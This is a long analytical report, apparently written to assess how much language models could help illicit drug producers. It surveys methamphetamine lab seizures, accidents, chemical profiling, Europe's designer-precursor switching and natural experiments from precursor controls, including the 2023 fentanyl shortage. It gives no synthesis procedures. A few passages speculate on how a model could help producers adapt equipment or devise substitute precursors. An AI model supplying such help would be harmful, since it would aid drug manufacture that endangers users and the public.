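Small-scale methamphetamine production probably does not require specialized equipment. According to Scott and Dedel, basic laboratory equipment and household appliances are enough for a small site. Even in British Columbia, where most of the sites were large, 38 per cent of laboratories had at least some handmade apparatus.

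Handmade equipment could mean that the cook couldn't get anything better, or that the cook was skilled enough to build a substitute. Professional equipment is no clearer as evidence of skill, since anyone with money can buy apparatus they don't know how to use. The equipment entry on the form is informative about skill only alongside a measure of how well the site worked.

Equipment matters more at industrial scale. INCB's *Technical report on illicit drug manufacturing equipment* (2025) finds a notable increase in the size and sophistication of laboratories, and says that better equipment has raised efficiency, yield and product quality. It gives no effect sizes in its main findings, and some of the improvement could be due to better cooks, since sites that get better equipment may also get better cooks. The strongest test would compare the same site before and after an upgrade, but police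 can almost never do this because a seizure shuts the site down.

The equipment figures also cover more than synthesis. Countries in every region report seizing tableting machines, which press a finished drug into pills, more often than any other equipment. A shortage of these machines would affect how traffickers sell a drug, but it wouldn't stop anyone from making it. Most of the seized machines were new commercial products, but INCB reports growing use of second-hand, custom-made and modified equipment, which investigators find harder to trace to a supplier.

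The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) now keeps a monitoring list for equipment. The 1988 convention has tables of controlled chemicals but no equivalent for equipment, much of which has ordinary industrial uses. When INCB issued equipment guidelines in 2020, its president, Cornelis de Joncheere, hoped they would get governments to make more practical use of the convention's article on equipment. INCB's *Supporting Governments' efforts to prevent chemicals and equipment from being diverted* presents equipment monitoring as a complement to chemical controls. A large reaction vessel might be easier to notice than a new precursor, and a producer can't replace it by changing a molecule.

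The list is evidence that officials think equipment is a useful place to intervene, but not that equipment limits output. Producers who can have apparatus made to order are presumably not short of it for long. A language model might help a small group adapt equipment it already has.

### Fires, injuries and failed batches

Many cooks have accidents, as we would expect if they lacked skill. In British Columbia, fire was involved in a third of the laboratories that were running. In the United States, Drug Policy Facts' *Lab Fires and Explosions* quotes a federal assessment that counted 654 fires or explosions at methamphetamine laboratories in 2002 and 529 in 2003. Hargreaves (2000), in *Clandestine Drug Labs*, reports that explosions or poisonous chemicals had killed at least three laboratory suspects a year since 1995, and Scott and Dedel put deaths at about three to six a year.

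The national figures are hard to reconcile. Scott and Dedel say that police discover one in every five or six laboratories because of a fire or explosion. But DEA counted 6,400 seized laboratories in 1999, and the number had grown considerably by 2003. Even against the 1999 count, 529 fires would be only 8 per cent. Either the national database missed many fires or the one-in-five figure comes from places where fires were unusually common. Neither number is reliable as an accident rate until it is clear which explanation is right.

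Accidents are also an awkward measure of skill, because cooks who make more batches have more chances to have one. Scott and Dedel cite a survey in which a quarter of methamphetamine cooks had experienced a fire while cooking, and a study of small laboratories in which the average cook made four to six batches a month. Suppose a typical cook in the survey had made five a month for two years, or 120 batches. A one-in-four chance of at least one fire in 120 batches works out at about one fire per 400 batches. A cook could therefore have had a fire and still be fairly reliable from one batch to the next.

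Small sites do have more fires in total, which Scott and Dedel attribute largely to less-skilled cooks with more primitive equipment and premises. These causes occur together so often that the records can't show how much each contributes. Drug use may also contribute, since many small-scale cooks take what they make. Better advice would do little for a cook who knowingly takes risks.

Failed batches would be much better evidence than fires, but there are hardly any data on them, and none of the three case series gives a failure rate. A cook whose batch produces nothing can throw it away and try again, and police who arrive a week later will see the same laboratory capacity as if the batch had worked. This gap is serious because people who say a chatbot could help a novice succeed usually have in mind *s*, the share of attempts that work.

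### Which laboratories police find

The ways police find laboratories make some kinds of producer more likely to be caught than others. In British Columbia, general investigation accounted for 23 per cent of discoveries, tips to a crime hotline for 17 per cent, landlords and fire or hazardous-materials services for 13 per cent each, investigations of other crimes for 10 per cent and traffic stops for 7 per cent. The rest came from neighbours and other sources. A careful producer who worked in an isolated building, had no landlord and caused no fires would have avoided most of these routes to discovery.

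Even a moderate difference in detection rates can make seized laboratories very unrepresentative. If half of all cooks were careless, and police found 30 per cent of the careless ones and 10 per cent of the careful ones, three quarters of the seized laboratories would belong to careless cooks. Someone who studied only those records would greatly underestimate producers' competence and overestimate how much they could gain from advice.

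Seizure records can overrepresent large laboratories as well as small and failing ones. A national agency that goes after major traffickers will find more large sites, which also have more staff who might talk and more waste to dispose of. EU countries reported 237 dumping sites for drug production waste in 2024, 217 of them in the Netherlands and 20 in Belgium. Some of that waste must have come from laboratories that police had not found. Small producers have less to dump and may leave no comparable trace.

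This may partly explain why 60 per cent of the assembled laboratories in British Columbia were large, against perhaps 10 per cent in the United States. The definitions of "large" are close, at five kilograms and ten pounds per cycle, so they don't explain the difference. The province may really have had bigger laboratories, or its police may have missed the small ones. Diplock and colleagues suspected that police had found just a fraction of the total, because reported methamphetamine use among the province's school students was at least twice the American average while seizures were far fewer. This is weak evidence at best, because dealers could have brought the drug in from elsewhere.

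Reporting is also incomplete. The national database had 284 laboratories in Arkansas for 1999, while the state crime laboratory counted more than 540. DEA's *Clandestine Laboratory Seizures in the United States-1993* (1994) warns that its total of 270 mainly reflects seizures in which the agency took part. The records also depend on investigators' expertise. Bozenko (2021), in *Mexican Methamphetamine Manufacturing Investigations*, says that as production for the American market moved to Mexico, fewer American forensic chemists were called to clandestine laboratories, and many may now lack the skills to investigate one. If so, the American records may have become less informative just before chatbots arrived.

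The biggest omission is people who tried and gave up. Somebody who reads for a week and never buys anything leaves no police record, and somebody who buys glassware and then loses interest probably doesn't either. The DEA form separates seizures of chemicals or equipment alone from seizures of laboratories. A few of the former may involve people who gave up, but others involve the storerooms of successful producers. Seizure records don't include a count of attempts, so they can't be used to calculate the chance that an attempt succeeds or to measure directly how much a language model changes that chance.

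Counts of seized laboratories aren't a reliable indirect measure of uplift. If chatbots encouraged more novices to try, police might find more small laboratories, including many that would never have produced much. If chatbots taught existing cooks to work more safely, neighbours would have fewer fires to report, and seizures could fall while production rose. Changes in retail law and police budgets also affect the count. To learn anything about language models from future seizures, investigators would need to record whether a site had written instructions, who had taught the cook, and whether seized phones or computers contained relevant conversations with a chatbot. Even then, a conversation would show only that the cook had asked for help.

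## Chemical profiling and changes of production route

A seized drug usually contains some evidence of how it was made, even if police never find the laboratory. Chemical profiling uses that evidence to infer which class of precursor the producer started from. Chemists who repeat the analysis each year can see how long producers take to change route after a government restricts a precursor. That delay is ambiguous evidence of how much chemical expertise producers have.

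### How chemists infer a route

Illicitly made drugs are rarely pure. They may contain leftover starting material and by-products of side reactions that the cook did not remove. These impurities tend to differ with the class of precursor used. INCB's *Precursors, chemicals and equipment frequently used in the illicit manufacture* (2025) describes profiling as in-depth analysis that traces these by-products, partly to identify the precursors. Chemists compare the seized sample with reference samples made by known routes and look for the best match.

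Some samples do not closely match any known production route. In DEA's *CY 2022 Methamphetamine Profiling Program Report* (2025), chemists classified two samples from Thailand as "unknown" because they lacked the impurities needed for profiling. A third sample had several signs of one route but did not meet the programme's criteria, so DEA listed that route only as possible. An entirely new route is also hard to identify because chemists have no reference sample for it.

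Strict criteria make sense when one route dominates. In a hypothetical example, 1 per cent of samples come from a rare route, and chemists recognise 95 per cent of those but wrongly assign 2 per cent of all other samples to it. Out of 10,000 samples, they would attribute 293 to the rare route, 198 of them wrongly. A few unusual samples are therefore weak evidence that producers have changed route.

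The choice of samples is a separate source of error. DEA's *CY 2023 Annual Methamphetamine Report* (2025) profiles 706 of the 16,463 methamphetamine exhibits that its regional laboratories received. The programme excludes tablets and very impure material, and seizures in California account for about two thirds of the weight it covers. DEA warns that the samples do not represent all federal seizures. Seven samples contained traces of two variants of the same route, which suggests that somebody had mixed finished batches. A sample therefore does not always come from a single production batch.

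### Methamphetamine in the United States and Mexico

In the 1990s and early 2000s, American methamphetamine was made from either decongestants or industrial chemicals, and the industrial route gave a weaker drug. *The Dynamics of US Drug Markets*, by Midgette and Reuter, describes how this changed after Congress placed heavy controls on the decongestants in 2005 and Mexico adopted similar ones. Around 2009, a technical advance made it cheaper to get a potent drug from the industrial chemicals. That route has dominated the American market since 2014.

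DEA attributed 99.6 per cent of its samples from the second half of 2022 and 98.4 per cent of its 2023 samples to the industrial class. Chemists could not classify most of the remaining samples, so the small drop does not indicate that producers were returning to decongestants.

The share of samples in which DEA could not identify the chemical used to make the main precursor rose from 0.9 per cent in the second half of 2021 to 6.4 per cent in 2023. Producers may have started using a new chemical, or they may have left fewer traces of one they already used.

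The new class of route came to dominate the market about nine years after the American law, but producers needed less time than that to learn the chemistry. They already knew the industrial route in the 1990s and had little reason to improve it until decongestants became hard to get in Mexico, where most production for the American market now takes place.

Some American cooks kept using decongestants and adopted a simplified method for making small batches. The recipes Vidal and Décary-Hétu collected include this kind of adjustment to purchase quotas. It is hard to say how far the method spread. Midgette and Reuter report that seizures of domestic laboratories fell from 23,703 in 2004 to 890 in 2019, so at least among the laboratories police found, the method did not make up for the loss of other small sites. At most 1.6 per cent of the DEA's samples in 2023 could have been made from decongestants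 by any method. But drugs that people make for themselves, a few grams at a time, probably seldom appear in those samples.

Cooks could adopt the small-scale method without finding a new supplier or buying better equipment. It is therefore a better precedent for how written advice can help novices than the Mexican change of route, which required investment and bulk supplies of different chemicals.

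Not all producers elsewhere followed the Mexican example. DEA also profiled a few foreign samples, and attributed all five from Canada to the industrial class but both eligible samples from Turkey to the decongestant class. EUDA reports that authorities in the EU seized 6.4 tonnes of decongestant precursors in 2024. Seven samples are too few to prove much, but the contrast is consistent with producers using whatever class they can get locally, even when another route is well known.

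### Europe's succession of designer precursors

European producers have mostly changed precursors by buying a designer precursor and converting it into the controlled one before making the drug. The final stage can then stay the same, so profiling the drug may not reveal the change. Seizures of precursors are better evidence of it.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025) dates the first designer precursors to around 2010. It gives yearly seizures of key precursors, which contain the core of the drug's molecule, and the dates on which the EU listed new designer precursors of amphetamine:

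| Year | Key precursors seized (tonnes) | Designer share | Amphetamine designer precursors newly listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 23.0 | 80% | 0 |
| 2013 | 90.7 | 59% | 1 |
| 2014 | 15.1 | 77% | 0 |
| 2015 | 16.1 | 45% | 0 |
| 2016 | 22.2 | 70% | 0 |
| 2017 | 49.5 | 72% | 0 |
| 2018 | 81.0 | 87% | 0 |
| 2019 | 52.9 | 74% | 0 |
| 2020 | 42.6 | 85% | 4 |
| 2021 | 23.9 | 70% | 0 |
| 2022 | 47.6 | 86% | 1 |
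| 2023 | 145.3 | 90% | 1 |

After the EU listed the first of these substances in late 2013, seizures of it dropped sharply. A successor emerged in 2018. According to the European Commission, producers expected the EU to ban it too and quickly moved to another. The EU then listed both in 2020.

The European Commission says that listing a substance can easily take a year and that criminals can design a new one in less time. This is hard to reconcile with seizures of designer precursors, which fell from 53 tonnes to 7 after 2013 and did not pass their old level until 2018. Producers may have gone back for a while to traditional precursors, which made up more than half of the total in 2015, or they may have switched quickly to something that customs officers didn't recognise. New designer precursors often have no standard name, and officers' handheld identification devices may have no reference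 for them. Dating a switch by the first large seizure therefore puts it too late.

Seized tonnages are also a small and unstable share of the trade. Based on the European Commission's estimates, the key precursors seized in 2022 were 13 to 24 per cent of what European consumption alone would have required, and Europe also makes these drugs for export. A few large seizures or a change in policing can alter a year's total.

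According to EUDA, one closely related series made up more than 99 per cent by weight of the alternative chemicals for making the main amphetamine precursor that European authorities seized in 2024. Producers were mostly using that series, although they may have had dozens of options. INCB's worldwide incident reports for the same year included 147 chemicals.

### The fall in 2024

That series was among the designer precursors that the UN voted to control in March 2024. EUDA reports that EU seizures of chemicals for making synthetic drugs fell from 178 tonnes in 2023 to 64 tonnes in 2024, and attributes the fall to the new international controls. Its figures cover a somewhat wider range of chemicals than the Commission's.

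This interpretation is uncertain for two reasons. First, the 2023 total was more than three times the ten-year average of about 54 tonnes, so some fall was likely anyway. Second, the UN controls took effect only near the end of 2024, although they could have had an earlier effect if suppliers stopped selling in anticipation. China, an important source of these chemicals, also introduced controls on families of precursors in September 2024.

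EUDA's explanation is more plausible when these seizures are compared with those of chemicals that the vote did not cover. Seizures of the amphetamine series fell by 67 per cent and of MDMA precursors by 63 per cent. Seizures of decongestant precursors, which were already under control, fell by only 18 per cent, and those of cathinone precursors rose by 22 per cent. If customs officers had simply been less active, seizures of all four groups should have fallen by similar amounts. The cathinone figure is a weak comparison because it involves less than three tonnes, nearly all of which came from the Netherlands.

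The controls seem to have delayed producers without stopping them from looking for substitutes. Spain seized two tonnes of new, uncontrolled alternatives in 2025, according to preliminary data, so the first visible replacements appeared between about 10 and 21 months after the vote. Authorities had been seizing far more of the old series, so a full replacement, if one comes, will have taken longer.

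### Many chemists or a few suppliers

When producers switch routes quickly, it may be because chemical knowledge is plentiful. The European Commission reports that police and chemistry specialists saw "hardly any limitations" to what makers of designer precursors could invent. Regulators also found it fairly easy to anticipate new designer precursors. Most of the derivatives that the UN controlled in 2024 had never turned up in illicit production, so officials had worked out in advance which relatives of known precursors producers might try next. A trained chemist working for a producer could presumably do the same.

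But a market can switch quickly even if very few people understand the chemistry. One capable supplier can devise a substitute and sell it to hundreds of cooks, who need only learn how to convert it. The concentration of European seizures in one series fits this explanation well but does not prove it, since many independent chemists might all choose the cheapest option.

Chemists could profile the precursors instead of the finished drugs to test whether a few makers supply everyone or many groups invent their own substitutes. If a few makers supply everyone, a new designer precursor should appear in several countries at about the same time, with similar impurities. If many groups invent their own, different substitutes should appear in different places, and closing one factory should have little effect elsewhere. Messages and payment records from arrested suppliers could also reveal who proposed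 the new substance.

A language model adds little for people who already have access to the knowledge, as most would if it is plentiful. But if a few specialists supply everyone, they probably know much more than ordinary cooks, and a model might let more people do their work. Chemical manufacturers or traders who already have a plant but lack the right idea would be best placed to benefit. A cook who can buy the substitute ready-made doesn't need to invent it, and a lone novice who invented one would still have nobody to make it.

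Production can also move quickly from one country to another. China banned fentanyl and its variants as a class in 2019. Midgette and Reuter report that American seizures of fentanyl in the mail fell by 93 per cent between fiscal years 2018 and 2020, yet they find no visible effect on the American market. Producers in Mexico now make most of the supply from precursors that often come from China. Simpler methods of making fentanyl had already spread online without the help of chatbots. This written information probably helped the producers, who did not have to develop the chemistry themselves.

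### Why a switch can take years

A slow switch between production routes may mean that producers lack expertise. Mexican methamphetamine is the best example. Producers had a known route, and Midgette and Reuter describe suitable industrial precursors as readily available internationally, but the product was inferior until somebody solved a technical problem. A language model that could have solved it a few years earlier would have been very valuable to a large organisation, although such organisations are generally expected to gain little from chemical information.

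Other delays seem to have more to do with supply. Some of the designer precursors that the EU listed in 2020 stayed highly available, which the European Commission attributes to the lack of international controls at the time. European producers did not need to switch precursors while factories abroad could still sell them the old ones. More recently, Dailyfly's *DEA Report Finds Fentanyl Purity Falling, But no Less Dangerous* (2025) quotes the DEA's assessment that many fentanyl cooks in Mexico are having difficulty obtaining some key precursors. These cooks already know how to make the drug, but they might lack the expertise to make it from something else, so supply may not be the only constraint.

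Prices could help to separate the two explanations. If suppliers are scarce, the price of the substitute precursor should rise. If expertise is scarce, the substitute may stay cheap while organisations pay more for chemists who can use it. The quality of the first batches after a switch would also help. Poor batches that improve over several months suggest that cooks are learning, whereas good batches from the start suggest that they knew the route and lacked only the precursor. Profiling laboratories already measure quality and route, so they could look for this pattern if they had enough samples from the months around a switch.

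The distinction greatly affects the estimate of uplift. Suppose governments impose an effective control every 36 months, and each one halves production for 12 months while producers find a substitute and arrange its supply (these numbers are also invented). Average output would be 83.3 per cent of what it would be without controls. If a model shortened each disruption to nine months, average output would rise to 87.5 per cent, an increase of 5 per cent. But if producers started designing the substitute and looking for a factory to make it at the same time, and the design took three months while the search took 12, a model that cut the design time to a day would not increase output.

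Precursor switching had already sped up before chatbots arrived, as had the growth in new psychoactive substances. European producers took about five years to replace the first listed designer precursor in bulk, but less than two to move on from the one that emerged in 2018. Because listing takes so long, the substance that the EU listed in 2023 was probably in use before ChatGPT came out. Claims that traffickers now use AI to find alternatives therefore need direct evidence of that use.

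## What happened when precursor supplies were cut

Producers who take years to change route may be learning new chemistry, looking for new suppliers, or both. A sudden loss of precursors is easier to interpret because cooks still have the same knowledge and equipment just after a supplier closes. If output falls then, the missing chemicals are the likely reason. Economists call this a natural experiment, an unplanned event that changes one input and leaves the others alone.

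The method works only if nothing else important changed at the same time. It also requires a measure of output, but nobody keeps production statistics for illegal drugs, so researchers have to use prices, purity, seizures, hospital admissions and deaths, all of which can change for other reasons.

A clear fall in output after a crackdown can show that producers cannot quickly replace a lost precursor, but not that they were short of it before. Suppose a market has enough precursors for 100 batches a month but only enough skilled cooks for 60 (invented numbers). If a crackdown cuts the precursors to 50 batches' worth, output falls from 60 to 50. The number of skilled cooks limited output before the crackdown, and the supply of precursors limits it afterward. Evidence of an earlier precursor shortage would have to come from a case where production rose after a new source of precursors opened.

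### The American closures of 1995

The best-studied case began in mid-1995, when the US government shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided over half of the precursors for the country's methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) examined price and purity records, hospital and treatment admissions, drug tests of arrestees, and crime figures. Much of the data came from California.

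The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. If the price is for a gram as sold, buyers paid more than 13 times as much for the same amount of pure drug. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 per cent and treatment admissions by 35 per cent. Methamphetamine use among arrestees fell by 55 per cent and felony methamphetamine arrests by 50 per cent. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial reduction in property or violent crime.

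Changes in hospital or police practices are unlikely to explain the fall in admissions and arrests. Giommoni and colleagues note that hospital admissions for cannabis, heroin and cocaine did not change. The drug's purity also fell by more than half within months, and few events other than the cut in precursor supplies could plausibly have caused that.

The price returned to its original level within four months, but purity, admissions and arrests took up to 18 months to approach their earlier levels. Judging by price alone would have put the end of the shortage more than a year too early, because sellers were charging the original price for a much weaker product.

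The producers probably did not need to learn much chemistry to recover. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) describes how each of a series of federal laws from 1988 onwards led producers to switch to still-unregulated sources of the same precursors. Finding those sources took commercial knowledge, such as who was selling and which sales the law covered.

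The closures may not have been the only cause of the fall in purity. A federal law that tightened control of the same class of precursor also dates from 1995, and other researchers attribute a collapse in the market to that law. The estimated fall in purity is 70 percentage points in one analysis and 68 in the other, so they probably measured the same collapse. Because the closures and the law both restricted precursors, the uncertainty matters little for the argument about bottlenecks, but it makes it hard to say which kind of government action works.

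### State limits on cold medicines

The 1995 shock was exceptionally large, so Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg studied the effects of a more typical measure. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 American states restricted retail sales of cold medicines that contain methamphetamine precursors. Most of them limited purchases, moved the products behind a counter or into a locked cabinet, and required identification, and 24 also required shops to keep a logbook.

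The states acted at different times, so the researchers could compare a state that had just introduced a law with states that had not yet done so. They controlled for permanent differences between states, nationwide changes in a given month, and each state's own trend. This design is stronger than a before-and-after comparison because a national change in the drug market would affect both groups of states.

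The researchers estimate that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 per cent. The decline was largest among small laboratories, so domestic output fell by less, about 25 per cent. They found no evidence that the quality-adjusted price rose or that arrests for possession and sale changed. Consumption did not change significantly either, judging by positive drug tests among employees and hospital patients.

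Dobkin and colleagues conclude that users could get methamphetamine made elsewhere. The DEA had evidence that imports from Mexico increased around the same time. In one of the studies that Giommoni and colleagues reviewed, Freylejer and Orr estimate that the controls raised the cost of domestic production by 114 to 190 per cent, but that a shift to Mexican imports removed 62 to 83 per cent of the effect on prices.

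The study is good evidence that consumption did not collapse, but weaker evidence that it stayed the same. According to Freylejer and Orr, imports already supplied about 60 per cent of the market near the Mexican border and 40 per cent in the areas farthest from it. A 25 per cent cut in domestic output would therefore have removed only 10 to 15 per cent of total supply, even if imports had not grown. A change that small could be hard to detect in drug tests, especially since the workplace data end in April 2006.

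The estimate for laboratories could also be too high or too low. If some cooks started buying medicines in a neighbouring state, or moved there, the comparison states would have gained laboratories and the estimate would be too high. Logbooks also gave police the names of frequent buyers, and if this helped them find a larger share of the remaining laboratories, the count would understate the real decline. Dobkin and colleagues do find that their results hold when they control for several other possible influences.

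Still, the simplest interpretation is that access to precursors limited many small cooks. They had already been making the drug, and the laws didn't take away their experience or equipment. Some of the others presumably carried on with revised recipes like those Vidal and Décary-Hétu found, so written information may have helped them cope with a smaller supply.

### Why some controls worked and others failed

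Giommoni and colleagues reviewed 26 quantitative studies published between 2003 and 2023 and classed 14 of 37 interventions as effective. The success rate varied widely by type of control. Both closures of companies that diverted chemicals were effective, as were five of the ten controls on wholesale trade, but only seven of the 25 retail controls were. Even those seven results call for some caution, because a retail law could count as effective if it reduced the number of laboratories without affecting the drug's price or purity.

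One of the three reasons given for the failures is that some rules covered chemicals producers were not using. A 2005 American rule, for example, restricted mixtures containing an essential chemical for heroin, but producers generally used the pure chemical, which had been controlled since 1989. The rule had no visible effect, though it may have kept producers from turning to the mixtures later.

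Other controls restricted only the sources that small producers used. Mississippi's 2005 retail law reduced laboratory seizures by an estimated 63 per cent. After its 2010 prescription law, seizures fell by a further 50 per cent according to one study and 77 per cent according to another. The 2010 law had no effect on the price. Large producers do not buy precursors from pharmacies, so they could continue as before.

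The remaining failures occurred because suppliers found other sources or routes. In Czechia, where most methamphetamine production was small-scale, the government tightened its precursor rules in 2009. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) found no fall in overall methamphetamine arrests or non-fatal poisonings, but growing involvement of organised and foreign groups. Giommoni and colleagues explain that these groups could get precursors from neighbouring countries with weaker rules. The controls seem to have led to small producers being displaced by people with better supply connections.

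Some explanations for individual cases are weak. Canada introduced precursor controls in three stages between January 2003 and January 2004. Methamphetamine purity in the United States rose by about 16 percentage points after the first stage and 14 after the second, then fell by 14 after the third. The reviewers suggest that the policy backfired because Mexican producers filled the gap left by Canadian ones. But this does not explain why purity fell after the third stage, and unrelated changes in supply seem at least as likely an explanation.

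The duration of the effects varied a great deal:

| Event | Drug | Main changes | How long they lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 US chemical controls | Heroin | Price up 93%, purity down 40% | 2–5 years |
| 1989 US chemical controls | Cocaine | Price up 36%, purity down 4% | 1–2 years |
| 1995 US supplier closures | Methamphetamine | Price tripled, purity fell from 90% to 20% | 4 months for price, up to about 18 for purity |
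| 2006 US rule on one essential chemical | Cocaine | Price up 100%, past-year use down 32% | Little or no recovery after 5–8 years |
| 2007 closure of a company in Mexico | Methamphetamine | US past-year use down 35% | Partial recovery by 2013 |

Giommoni and colleagues suggest that methamphetamine supply recovers fastest because its producers can relocate and have more alternative precursors. They estimate that the effects usually last four months to two years, although the effects on use after the 2007 closure apparently lasted much longer. The closure may not have caused all of that long decline in use, since Mexico banned the main precursors altogether in 2008.

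The cocaine result from 2006 is the most surprising in the review. If restricting a single essential chemical really doubled the American price and kept use down for years, other countries should have seen a similar effect, because their cocaine also comes from South America. No study that met the review's criteria had tested this. Giommoni and colleagues call for such tests, and quote Jonathan Caulkins, a drug policy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who described the reported effects as "unprecedented and wholly unanticipated".

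The evidence is also narrow. Twenty of the 26 studies are about the United States, three are about Australia, and Canada, Mexico and Czechia have one each. Twenty-three cover methamphetamine, three cover cocaine and one covers heroin, with some covering more than one drug. None covers fentanyl, and the most recent precursor control they examine dates from 2010, before designer precursors were common. J. K. Cunningham is the lead author of 11 of the studies, including the only one on heroin, so the agreement among the studies is not fully independent. The reviewers rated seven studies as having a high risk that other events influenced the results.

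### A possible fentanyl shortage in 2023

In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (*Science*, January 2026), Kasey Vangelov and colleagues examine the largest recent case. American deaths from synthetic opioids had risen more than 25-fold in 15 years. They began to fall in mid-2023, and by the end of 2024 the death rate was down by more than a third. The paper attributes much of the decline to a fentanyl shortage that probably began with a reduced supply of precursors from China.

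*Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the average purity of seized fentanyl powder in DEA data rose to roughly 25 per cent in 2023, then fell to about 11 per cent by the end of 2024. The number of fentanyl seizures reported by forensic laboratories fell by 37 per cent between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024. Researchers also counted Reddit posts complaining of a fentanyl "drought", checking by hand that the posts were about fentanyl, and found that these complaints surged from July 2023. EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews, reports that use of the word "drought" rose 10 to 15 times that year.

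None of these measures is convincing alone. Police might seize less because they are looking less, and a few worried users can start a wave of posts. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* objects that lower purity does not mean dealers are selling fewer pills or bags. This is a fair point about what users can buy, but estimates of production depend on the weight of pure fentanyl, which falls if the same number of bags contain less of it.

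Opioid deaths and hospital admissions in Canada also began to fall in the third quarter of 2023. The United States gets most of its fentanyl as a finished drug from Mexico, whereas Canadian producers largely import precursors and make the drug themselves. A conflict between Mexican cartels or a crackdown at the American border should therefore have had little effect on Canada. Because Mexican and Canadian producers both rely on Chinese precursors, Vangelov and colleagues consider a disruption in China the most plausible common cause.

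The timing of the Chinese controls weakens the case that they caused the shortage. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to cooperate on drug enforcement in November 2023, after which the Chinese government removed advertisements for precursors, shut down online marketplaces and warned chemical companies. Those actions could have prolonged the shortage, but they cannot have started it, because users were already complaining about it in July. China may have acted earlier in the year, but Fortune (2026) reports that information on exactly what its government did is limited. Peter Reuter, who co-wrote the paper, told the magazine only that "we thought we could make a case".

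Some evidence from the DEA bears more directly on bottlenecks than the number of deaths does. In its 2025 assessment, the agency reported that some Chinese suppliers had become wary of selling controlled precursors abroad, according to the Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*. That fits with the agency's finding that many Mexican cooks were having trouble getting key precursors. But the DEA has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge how many producers were short of precursors, or for how long.

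### Disputes over the explanation

*Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues, September 2026) is a replication that disputes the link between purity and deaths. It uses the same national purity series but examines deaths separately in four regions. Reported purity doubled between July 2022 and September 2023, from 12.8 to 25.8 per cent. Monthly death rates should have risen if purity were driving deaths, but they fell by 45 per cent in the Midwest, 20 per cent in the Northeast and 15 per cent in the South, and rose only in the West, by 9 per cent.

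Over the next year, purity and deaths fell together in every region. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that this may be a coincidence, since two series that both decline after the pandemic will be correlated whether or not one causes the other. To illustrate this, they compared overdose deaths with inflation and consumer sentiment and found raw correlations of 0.63 and −0.73, both stronger than the 0.37 that Vangelov and colleagues reported for purity and deaths.

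The purity figures may also be misleading. In 2023 and 2024 the DEA temporarily focused its sampling on wholesale seizures of more than 800 grams, which tend to be purer. This could have made the measured average rise and then fall even if the purity of the overall supply had not changed. Samples from the South made up 44 per cent of the powder the DEA tested in 2023, while the West contributed 14 per cent.

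This is a serious criticism of the claim that a national fall in purity explains the national fall in deaths, but it is weaker evidence that no shortage occurred. The statistical models cover only 15 and 12 months, so they could easily miss a real relationship. Without regional purity data, nobody can test whether the regions with the biggest shortages had the biggest falls in deaths. Dasgupta and colleagues accept that purity may have fallen in specific places.

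Urine tests are not affected by how police choose their samples. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* (2026) reports falling concentrations among people entering methadone treatment, which is consistent with weaker fentanyl on the street. But concentrations also fall when people use less fentanyl, so these tests cannot fully separate changes in supply from changes in use.

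Other explanations for the fall in deaths include wider distribution of naloxone (a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses), more treatment, safer habits, fewer new users and recovery from the pandemic. Midgette and Reuter (2026), in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, judge the changes in naloxone and in treatment with buprenorphine, a medicine for opioid addiction, too small to explain the fall. They also note that deaths involving stimulants without opioids stayed roughly flat, which suggests a change specific to the fentanyl market. Dasgupta and colleagues, however, cite falling deaths from stimulants as evidence of broader social causes. The two claims may be compatible, because many people who die with stimulants in their blood have also taken fentanyl, and those deaths would fall in a fentanyl shortage.

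When deaths peaked is harder to explain by a single shock. *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026) finds that overdose death rates peaked in 2020 in eight states, in 2021 in 17, and before mid-2023 in another 20. The decline therefore began before the supposed shortage in 45 states. But all four regions had their sharpest slowdown in 2024, when purity was falling. A shortage may well have accelerated a decline that was already under way for other reasons. This is close to the view of Caulkins and Reuter, who call reduced supply "one major contributor".

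The estimate of uplift depends mainly on whether producers made less fentanyl because they lacked precursors, and much less on whether the shortage explains most of the fall in deaths or a fifth of it. A lack of precursors seems likely to have reduced production, given users' reports of shortages, the parallel decline in Canada and the DEA's account of suppliers and cooks. But the evidence is considerably weaker than for methamphetamine in 1995, because no one knows which suppliers stopped selling, or when.

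### Whether the shortage has lasted

Earlier crackdowns suggested that a recovery could come within about two years. Driscoll (2026), in *Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths*, reports that the decline had already lasted longer than experts expected, although producers still had access to other chemicals and methods. Partnership to End Addiction notes that the *Science* paper could not explain this. Singer (2026), in *The Overdose Decline and the Limits of Single-Cause Explanations*, accepts that a shortage may have contributed but thinks the paper puts too little weight on drug markets' ability to adapt.

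Deaths have continued to fall. Dasgupta reports an estimated 66,937 overdose deaths in the 12 months to April 2026, 40.5 per cent below the peak in August 2023. But the decline has slowed. Reuter and his colleagues think this could be because producers in Mexico and Canada have found other sources of precursors.

The most recent measurements come from urine tests of people in treatment for substance use disorders. Tanz, Whitley and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations in Urine*, published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, find that trends differed greatly by region. In the West, fentanyl concentrations fell by 59 per cent between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, then rose by 268 per cent by the third quarter of 2026, to about 50 per cent above their early 2023 level. In the other three regions, concentrations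 in the third quarter of 2026 were still below their early 2023 level, by 38 per cent in the Northeast, 34 per cent in the Midwest and 65 per cent in the South.

The apparent shortage seems to have ended in the West. Its low point there came about a year after the first complaints of a drought. The rebound may reflect a change in the form of the drug rather than an increase in production. Among western deaths involving illegally made fentanyl, the share with evidence of powder rose by 74 per cent between early 2023 and late 2025, while the share with evidence of counterfeit pills fell by 72 per cent. Powder is generally stronger, so a switch from pills could raise concentrations even with no increase in users or doses.

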